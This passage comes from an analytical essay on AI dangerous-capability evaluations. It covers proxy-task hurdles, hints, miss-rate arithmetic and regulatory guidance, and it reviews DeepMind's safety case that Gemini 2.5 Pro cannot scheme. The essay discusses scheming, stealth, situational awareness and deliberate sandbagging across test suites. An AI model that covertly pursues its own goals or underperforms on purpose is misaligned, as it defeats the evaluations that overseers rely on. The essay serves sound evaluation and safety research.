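Later work supports the general warning, but model size does not reliably predict which models a hurdle will stop. The misunderstanding on the n-back task fits Hu and Frank's pattern, since it affected the weakest models. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, however, OpenAI's o4-mini reproduced only about 2.5% of known software flaws and often stopped early to ask a user for confirmation. They did not see this behavior in any of the other ten models, some of which were smaller. An automatic reply telling the model to continue might have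 removed the hurdle.

An evaluator therefore can't assume that the result of a paired comparison on one model holds for the next. A cheap small model is useful for finding hurdles, but some of them will not affect a frontier model, and a frontier model's habits may turn a feature that was harmless to the small model into a hurdle. At a minimum, the evaluator should repeat the comparison on the model that the safety claim is about.

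### Graded hints and subtasks

Some difficulties are hard to remove but easy to reduce with a hint. If the evaluator gives hints in small steps, the step at which the model begins to succeed indicates what it was missing.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, March 2024) tried to measure the amount of help a model needs. The tests covered skills that a model might use to spread on its own, such as setting up an email account or a Bitcoin wallet. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public version of these tests, describes the method. Researchers divided each task into milestones. If an agent failed a milestone in all ten unaided runs, they sampled 16 possible actions at each step and ranked them by the probability the model gave them. An expert then chose one that made progress. Choosing the action at rank i cost

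log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help.

Choosing the action at the top of the list counts as 1 bit of help, and choosing the one at rank 16 counts as about 8.1. A low total suggests that the model was close to succeeding. But a step counts as 1 bit even when the model's top-ranked action is right, so eight easy steps add about as much to the total as one very hard step. The bits for individual steps are more useful for finding hurdles. If the steps that took the most bits all involve an awkward website, the expert has mostly been helping the model get past the website.

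The method needs an expert at every step. It also has not worked well as public software, and Inspect Evals later removed this part of the tests because it was broken.

Milestones have stayed in use longer than the measure of expert help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still recommends them as a way to capture gradual improvement that a pass-or-fail score would miss. But they can also make a failure look more conclusive than it is. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reports that two early Gemini models failed all ten unaided runs at each of the four milestones of the "Implement paper" task. Phuong and colleagues calculated that the probability of completing the whole task was below one in 2,700. By the same method, ten failures at a single milestone would give an upper limit of about 28%. The lower figure depends on treating the four milestones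 as separate evidence, which would not be valid if one hurdle, such as a bad editor, had caused the failures at all four.

The runs also began from states the researchers had prepared, which may differ from those an agent would reach by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a finding by Højmark and colleagues (2024) that estimates based on milestones can understate success on complete tasks. This can happen when an agent skips a milestone or reaches the goal by another route.

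*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) divides 40 professional-level hacking challenges into subtasks, each a question with a short answer. In a challenge involving one-time passwords, the agent must first name the file that contains the login details, then the file with the flaw, and, after further questions, give the flag. The agent keeps its memory from one question to the next. Evaluators can compare how often it captures the flag with and without the earlier questions.

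With the questions, four of the eight models captured more flags, three captured fewer and one captured the same number. The largest change was for Llama 3.1 405B, which went from 3 flags to 6. Even if it kept all three of its original flags, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.25, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the hints, because the turn limit changed from 15 for a whole challenge to 5 for each question.

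OpenAI's o1-preview captured only 10% of the flags in each condition but answered 47% of the subtasks correctly. It therefore had skills that the number of captured flags did not reveal, but these results do not show whether a hurdle or a lack of other skills stopped it from finishing more of the tasks.

More recent benchmarks vary what the agent knows at the start. CyberGym, by Wang and colleagues, has four levels. At the lowest, the agent receives only the program's code. The second level adds a description of the flaw, the third adds a record of where the program crashed, and the highest adds the repair that fixed it. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws from the code alone, about 9% with the description, and many more with the crash record and the repair. Part of the first increase comes from the scoring, because an agent without the description may find a different flaw and get no credit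 for it.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to attacks on websites and company networks. For websites, the agent first receives only the address, then a list of vulnerable pages, then the type of flaw on each page. For networks, it receives an entry point, then a map, then specific flaws and other hints. The best of the six systems tested, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, succeeded on 16.1% of the website tasks with the least information and 33.0% with more concrete hints. On the network tasks, its success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. The score with a map is the relevant one for an insider who already knows the network. An outsider who would have to find the vulnerable pages himself gains more from a model that can also search for them.

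### Practice in the same format

When the evaluator can't remove a hurdle, for instance because the scoring software requires it, they can instead train the model on harmless tasks in the same format. In the hacking example, the model could practise finding encoded flags in ordinary folders, with no security to break. If the model then does better on the real challenges, unfamiliarity with the format had probably been lowering its score. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt is an easier substitute, and often the only option for outside evaluators, who usually can't train a developer's model.

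Training can change more than the model's familiarity with the format, so the evaluator should run all four versions from the earlier design before and after training. Afterwards, the model should do almost perfectly on encoded flags when the password is displayed. If it doesn't, the training has not removed the hurdle. Its score on real hacking with plain flags should stay the same. A rise would suggest that the practice tasks taught some of the target skill, and a fall would suggest that the training damaged other abilities. The evaluator can attribute an improvement on the original challenges to the format only if that score is stable. The practice flags must differ from the real ones and from each other so that the model can't memorise them.

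### Checking that a hint does not give away the answer

A developer may object that the model succeeded only because the evaluator gave it the answer. An evaluator can do this even by accident. In the Cybench challenge with one-time passwords, the second question is which file contains the flaw. The third question includes the name of that file, because it is about an operator "used in google2fa.php". GPT-4o got the second question wrong but answered all the others correctly and captured the flag.

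Hu and Frank distinguish reducing a task's extraneous demands from making the task itself easier. In an arithmetic test, replacing a word problem with a bare sum removes the need to read, whereas using smaller numbers makes the arithmetic easier. Similarly, in a hacking test, a hint about how to submit the flag removes an extraneous demand. A hint that names the flaw makes the hacking itself easier, and the evaluator needs to know how much easier.

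One check is to give the hint to people or models known to lack the target skill. If they also succeed, the hint has replaced the skill. Another is to give the model the hint without the materials it would need to do the work, such as the program's code. If it still produces the answer, the answer came from either the hint or its training data. The evaluator can also add an equally long but useless hint to the original task. If that improves the model's performance, the improvement came from having extra text rather than from its content.

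The results on the easier version provide a further check, because the model should still do worse on tasks that demand more of the target skill if that skill still matters. In Cybench, the hardest challenge took the fastest human team almost 25 hours. Even with subtasks that specified the type of attack, none of the models could carry it out, so the hint had not removed the need for the skill.

Whether a hint gives away too much also depends on the threat. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) avoids the two highest levels of CyberGym because the crash record and the repair reveal parts of the solution. But Wang and colleagues included the repair because real attackers study published repairs to learn how to attack systems that haven't installed them yet. For that threat, the repair is public, so withholding it adds extraneous difficulty. An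 attacker looking for unknown flaws has no repair to study, so success on a test that provides one shows little about that threat.

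## Deciding how much a failure shows

Evaluators who have removed every hurdle they could find still have to decide what a failure means. The failure makes it less likely that the model can do the threat task, but how much less depends on the miss rate.

Let π be the probability, judged before the test, that the model can do the threat task, and let q be the miss rate. Assume for now that a model without the capability always fails the proxy. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a model can do the threat task even though it failed is

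qπ ÷ (qπ + 1 − π).

If π is 30%, the results are:

| Miss rate | Probability of the capability after a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.78 | 25% |
| 1 | 30% |

A failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable by the miss rate, q. If q is 1, every capable model fails, so a failure doesn't change the odds. When the proxy is a suite with a pass threshold, q is the probability that a capable model scores below the threshold, not the share of questions it gets wrong.

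Some incapable models will pass by guessing or because they memorised the answers, but this has a fairly small effect on how much a failure shows. If the miss rate is 0.5 and 20% of incapable models pass, the probability that a failing model has the capability is 21%, compared with 18% if no incapable models pass.

The starting probability, π, matters much more. If the evaluator already thinks it 80% likely that the model has the capability, a failure on a test with a miss rate of 0.5 lowers that probability only to 67%, and even a miss rate of 0.05 leaves it at 17%. The same test can therefore give good reassurance about an old model but little about its successor. The evaluator has to base π on other evidence, such as the previous model's results and the new model's performance on related work. People will disagree about π, and a developer who wants to release the model has a motive to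 choose a low value, so it is best to show the result for several values.

By the same formula, a single failure can lower the probability from 30% to 1% only if the miss rate is about 2.4% or lower. To show this with a human baseline at 95% confidence, an evaluator would need 126 skilled people to attempt the test and all of them to pass.

### Why more tasks may not help

Adding tasks seems to be an easier way to lower the probability that the model is capable, but it doesn't help if the same hurdle causes every failure. Suppose the model fails five tasks, each with a miss rate of 0.5. If a different hurdle in each task stops capable models, and the hurdles act independently, the chance that a capable model fails all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The probability that the model is capable then falls from 30% to about 1%. But if one shared hurdle causes all five failures, a capable model that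 fails the first task will also fail the other four, so the probability stays at 18%, where it was after the first failure.

In most suites, failures are partly independent and partly due to a shared cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something in the common setup, such as a harness that cuts off long outputs, makes a capable model fail every task. Otherwise, it fails each task independently with probability 37.5%. The miss rate on any single task is still 50%. After five failures, the probability that the model is capable is 8.1%, and further failures in the same setup can't lower it below 7.9%. Failing one additional task in a different harness and format, also with a 50% miss rate, lowers it to about 4%.

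An evaluator can rarely estimate the probability of a shared fault, but can list what the tasks have in common. The tasks may use the same harness, answer format, scoring software and token budget, and often the same few people wrote them. If the evaluator can use the transcripts to trace failures on different tasks to one cause, those failures count as roughly one piece of evidence. The estimate of one in 2,700 for the early Gemini models may be far too low for this reason. Sandbagging has the same effect as a shared fault, since a model that deliberately underperforms would probably do so throughout the suite.

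*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends diverse test items because they reduce the risk that a shared peculiarity affects the results. To support a claim that a model lacks a capability, the items should differ in how the model has to work and answer. Forty hacking challenges on forty different programs are not diverse in this sense if they all require the model to decode a flag.

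### Where an estimate of the miss rate can come from

The most direct evidence of how much a failure shows comes from testing models already known to be capable. In cybersecurity, evaluators can now take a model that has broken into a realistic network and run it on an older proxy. If it fails, the proxy misses at least one dangerous model. A pass is less informative, because a very strong model may cope with extraneous difficulty that would stop a model only just able to do the harm. Hu and Frank found that extra demands usually reduce weaker models' performance more. For novel biological weapons, no public evidence shows that any model can do the threat task, so evaluators can't run this test.

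Paired comparisons show how much a particular hurdle lowers a model's score. In the invented experiment with encoded flags, the model solved 18 challenges without the encoding but failed 15 of those 18 (83%) with it. This is a rate for single challenges, so evaluators still have to convert it into the chance that the model stays below the threshold. The rate also leaves out the effect of any hurdle that nobody thought to remove, so the true miss rate is probably higher.

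Human baselines can reveal unsuspected obstacles in a test, but people and models fail for different reasons, and the samples are usually small. Counting the failures that reviewers class as spurious gives a rough idea of how often something other than a lack of skill stopped the model. It doesn't give the miss rate, because nobody knows whether a model that failed for a spurious reason could do the threat task.

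An expert's guess is the weakest source of evidence, but often the only one. It deserves more trust if the expert has predicted such results accurately before. Goemans and colleagues suggest "prediction evals" for a related purpose, to measure how accurately someone can forecast how a model's test results will carry over to untested conditions.

None of these sources is good enough to support a single figure for q, so the evaluator should work out a plausible range and base any claim of safety on the upper end. If the evidence is compatible with any value from 0.1 to 0.8, a failure lowers a starting probability of 30% to somewhere between 4% and 26%. A safety claim that requires the probability to be as low as 4% is then not justified.

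### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

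As the reviewers describe it, the argument has two parts. The first is that a misaligned model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled people and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own nature and surroundings that it can use, to cause severe harm. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on proxy tasks for both.

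DeepMind used eleven tasks to test situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues found that in nine of them, the model had to notice that a setting prevented it from finishing its work and then change the setting. The other two each tested something else, so Barrett and colleagues counted about three distinct tests.

The probability given by the formula depends heavily on the number of independent failures. Suppose, for illustration, that the starting probability is 30% and the miss rate is 0.5 for each test. Eleven independent failures would leave a probability of 0.02%, three would leave 5%, and one would leave 18%.

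A model could also have failed these tasks because it used its tools badly or gave up too soon, even if it understood its situation. All the tasks took place in a similar technical environment, and most of them in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up over time through a model's memory.

Whether the tool use is extraneous depends on the threat. A model would also need to use tools to sabotage its developer's code, so one that fails for lack of tool skill may be unable to do the harm. But then the developer should claim that the model is bad with tools, not that it lacks situational awareness. The claim about tools is likely to stop being true sooner, because developers work hard to improve that skill and a better harness can partly make up for a lack of it.

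The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show the behaviours these tasks measure, but only weakly supported the broad claim that it lacks the situational awareness it would need to do harm in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on the stealth tests. Only two of the five tests provided meaningful evidence that the model lacked stealth. In another, poor planning would have caused the same failure as poor stealth.

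To reach these verdicts, the reviewers asked of each claim whether the results would be more likely if it were true than if it were false. The miss rate expresses this comparison as a number, but the reviewers reported their answers on a five-level scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They said they left out numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and a more exact way of combining the results would not have settled the main disagreements, which were about whether the tasks measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

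These are good reasons not to publish a single number. But two readers can both accept a verbal level such as "moderate" and have very different probabilities in mind. For future safety cases, Goemans and colleagues propose instead assigning a probability to every claim and carrying it through the whole argument. A range with stated assumptions avoids the worst problems of both single numbers and verbal levels. A reader who sees 0.02%, 5% and 18% side by side, with the number of separate tests behind each, can at least tell what the disagreement is about.

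The second part of the argument also has a problem because it accepts failure on either suite. Suppose a model capable of scheming would fail each suite 20% of the time, independently. It would fail at least one 36% of the time, but both only 4% of the time. Accepting failure on either suite therefore gives a much higher miss rate than requiring failure on both. Barrett and colleagues also recommend requiring both, for a different reason. They think a model with only one of the two abilities could still cause severe harm, for example because its prompt already contains the information it would otherwise have to work out.

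Their verdict is limited because they set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural bias, and had little contact with DeepMind. They also judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they were unsure whether DeepMind had used it for that or meant it as research. DeepMind had already listed several of the problems, including that its tests might be too hard or too specific and that its human baselines were few and noisy. The reviewers' main complaint about these admissions is that the case neither resolved the problems nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

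The reviewers also doubt that tests of a model's behaviour can ever be enough on their own. Engineers of safety-critical systems often have to show that the probability of a dangerous failure is around one in a billion, and the reviewers know of no way to do this by testing alone. In an inability argument, seven independent failures, each on a test with a miss rate of 5%, would reduce a 30% starting probability that the model has the capability to below one in a billion. But if there is even a 1% chance that one fault would make a capable model fail all seven tests, the probability can't fall below 0.4%.

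### Repair, discount or withdraw

If the evaluator knows what a task's hurdle is and can remove it, it is usually best to repair the task and run it again. In the example with encoded flags, the repair raised the model's score above the danger threshold, which settled the question more clearly than any estimate of the miss rate could have. If the model still fails after the repair, that failure is stronger evidence than the first that it lacks the capability.

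Some hurdles are so built into a task that it is better to replace the task than to try to repair it. For example, a single-session test can't measure what a model learns over several sessions. A replacement in a different format is preferable because it is less likely to share a hurdle with the old task. Replacing a task takes more work than repairing it, because the new task needs its own reference solution, human baseline and threshold.

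An evaluator who has no time for either can keep the task and lower the score that triggers an alarm. Goemans and colleagues propose these conservative thresholds to allow for two kinds of underelicitation. Someone may find a better way to use the model than the evaluators did, or an attacker such as a state may train it on private data the evaluators don't have. If the threshold is low enough, a model that scores below it will still fall short of the dangerous level after improving in these ways.

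If a hurdle lowers scores without reducing them to zero, evaluators can compensate by lowering the threshold that sets off the alarm. Suppose that with a threshold of 50%, half of the capable models score too low to set off the alarm, and 5% of the harmless ones set it off. With a threshold of 30%, only 10% of the capable models score below it, but 30% of the harmless ones set off the alarm. Among 100 models, 30 of them capable, lowering the threshold reduces the number of capable models missed from 15 to 3 but raises the number of false alarms from about 4 to 21. The probability that a model scoring below the threshold is capable falls from 18% to 6%.

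On these figures, the lower threshold is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is at least one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. For the harms that inability arguments concern, a miss is normally far worse than that. False alarms still do harm, because they delay useful models and burden legitimate users, such as security researchers, with refusals. A company that has seen many false alarms may also stop taking alarms seriously. False alarms do less harm if the company runs a more thorough test before imposing any restrictions.

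The evaluator also has to know roughly how much the hurdle lowers scores. In the study by Turtayev and colleagues, a better harness and more attempts raised GPT-4o's score from 31% to 93%. An evaluator with a danger threshold of 80% would have had to lower that threshold to about 30% to flag this model using the original setup. Few people would have chosen such a large margin without already knowing about the better harness.

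If an extraneous hurdle holds every model's score on a task at zero, no threshold can separate capable models from harmless ones. A threshold of zero flags them all. Any threshold above zero clears them all, so the miss rate is 1 and a failure doesn't change the probability that a model is capable. Scores just above zero are almost as bad. If a capable model has an independent 2% chance of succeeding at each task, it has a 45% chance of failing all 40 tasks in a suite, so even an alarm that goes off at the first success would often miss it.

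The developer can also narrow the claim to what the test showed, for instance that the model can't complete these attacks within 10 million tokens and without internet access. Barnett and Thiergart hold that if a developer can't justify the assumptions behind a test, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond the specific tasks tested.

A narrow claim is more honest, but it may no longer support the decision to release, since attackers don't have to respect the token limit. The developer therefore has to keep the narrower wording at every step of the argument, including the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues criticise DeepMind's case for not doing this. Its headline claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but its reasoning covered only severe harm through scheming in a particular internal deployment.

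If the remaining claim is too narrow to be useful, or the evidence can't rule out a miss rate close to 1, the developer should withdraw the inability argument. The model may still be safe, but the developer has to argue for that in another way, as OpenAI did for Astra by relying on safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulators could halt development when a developer's justifications are inadequate. They also say that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, so strict enforcement could stop most frontier development. A less drastic response is to treat the model as if it had the capability and protect it accordingly, but this is enough only if the safeguards would work against a model that really did have the capability.

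Developers should decide how to choose between these options before they see the scores. Otherwise they can repair the tasks on which they expect the model to fail again and discount the rest. The International Network counts preregistration as best practice. For AI tests, this means agreeing on the experiments and a draft of the report before work on the model begins. The draft can state, for example, that evaluators will repair and rerun a task if transcripts show a hurdle in more than a tenth of its failed runs.

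### What a report should disclose

Barrett and colleagues want developers to disclose enough for a reviewer to challenge the argument without having to guess at it. Their list covers the whole design of each test, the software and prompts, the thresholds and the reasons for them, the human baselines, and any measures against sandbagging. For a claim that depends on a failed proxy, a report should include at least:

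- the threat task, the actor, and the time, money, tools and information that the actor would have
- every known way in which the proxy is harder than the threat task, and what the evaluators did about it
- evidence that someone or something with the target skill can pass, such as a reference solution, a human baseline or the results of a model known to be capable
- the model version, harness, token budget, number of attempts, feedback and safeguards in force during the test
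- the raw score, the corrected score, and the number of failures with each cause
- which tasks share a harness, format or scorer, and how many separate tests the evaluators think they amount to
- the plausible range for the miss rate, and the conclusion at each end of it
- any tasks, thresholds or settings that the evaluators changed after seeing results
- what would overturn the claim, and when it expires.

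Developers can easily neglect the last item. Barrett and colleagues ask for explicit triggers for a new assessment, such as an update to the model or a wider deployment. The release of a much better public harness should also trigger one, since it can make an old failure irrelevant even if the model hasn't changed.

The International Network also recommends that evaluators record the settings they tried and discarded, which is useful for finding hurdles. If rewording one instruction doubled the score, the task probably depends heavily on its wording, and untried wordings might have raised the score further.

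Some of this information could help an attacker or give away the answers to the test. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations for an audit, but not instructions that would make misuse easier. When a developer has to withhold material, Barrett and colleagues want it to state in the report that the material exists, explain what part it plays in the argument and, where possible, give trusted reviewers controlled access. Developers can often safely describe the hurdles even when they can't safely publish the tasks. For example, a developer can report, without revealing any questions, that its biology test gives no credit for partly correct answers.

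### What official guidance requires

In the EU, the main document is the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025. It applies to providers of models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

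According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the chapter's third appendix requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both underelicitation and deception by the model. The elicitation must also match the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. The institute lists computing time, rate limits, tools, harnesses and fine-tuning as examples of what evaluators can adapt. A failed test that allowed only one attempt with an awkward tool would be hard to defend under this standard if the likely attacker could do better.

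The appendix also requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. External validity means that the test's results carry over to real conditions. An extraneous hurdle undermines it, because the model's failure then depends on something that exists only in the test. A reproducible test can still have this flaw, since a hurdle can produce the same misleading zero every time.

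Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories are generally expected to use state-of-the-art methods, but they may use a less advanced one if it can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. A simple, cheap proxy could qualify if it were strictly easier than the threat task, because every dangerous model would then pass it. A proxy with a miss rate of 50% would not qualify, however simple and cheap, because a model that failed it could still be dangerous.

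American guidance on these points is voluntary too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first public draft of its AI 800-2 guidance in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and states that such tests can't meet every evaluation objective. In August, NIST (2026) released a draft of another evaluation document, AI 200-2, for comment.

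The International Network takes three principles for designing a test from AI 800-2, which calls elicitation "performance optimisation". Results should be comparable between models, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. These principles can conflict. Uniform prompts make models easier to compare and tight budgets save money, but both are common sources of hurdles. The guide accepts that evaluators may need different prompts for different models to find out what a model can do. An inability argument is always about what a model can do, so realistic conditions should take priority over comparability and cost.

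Several of the guide's other recommendations would expose hurdles. The guide advises evaluators to measure the components of a skill separately if they could otherwise distort the result, which DeepMind's suite failed to do with awareness and tool use. It also advises them to choose automatic grading deliberately, because such grading favours skills that a machine can easily score, and to check the grader against human judgments on a representative sample. But the guide also recommends switching off inessential internet access to prevent cheating, which can create a hurdle in a proxy for an attacker who would be online.

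Like METR, the guide recommends tuning the setup on one set of items and reporting results from another. It suggests putting roughly 20% to 30% of the items in this final set, which is 8 to 12 tasks in a suite of 40. A model that fails every task in a final set of 8 could still have a true success rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence, even if the tasks contain no hurdles. The guide acknowledges that the number of items matters more than the percentage. Evaluators who want to rely on a failure need more than 8 to 12 tasks in the final set.

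NIST has also published statistical methods that could help find faulty items. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use a type of regression that estimates each item's difficulty and separates sources of variation in the scores. NIST reports that they applied it to 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks. An evaluator could use such estimates to find items that are much harder than their content suggests and inspect those first. The method can't detect a hurdle that affects every item equally, because it looks the same as a lack of skill.

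The International Network's guide explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. It also does not cover tests of agents in any depth, although most proxies for cyberattacks are tests of agents. An evaluator who follows all of its advice must therefore still decide how likely it is that a dangerous model would have failed.
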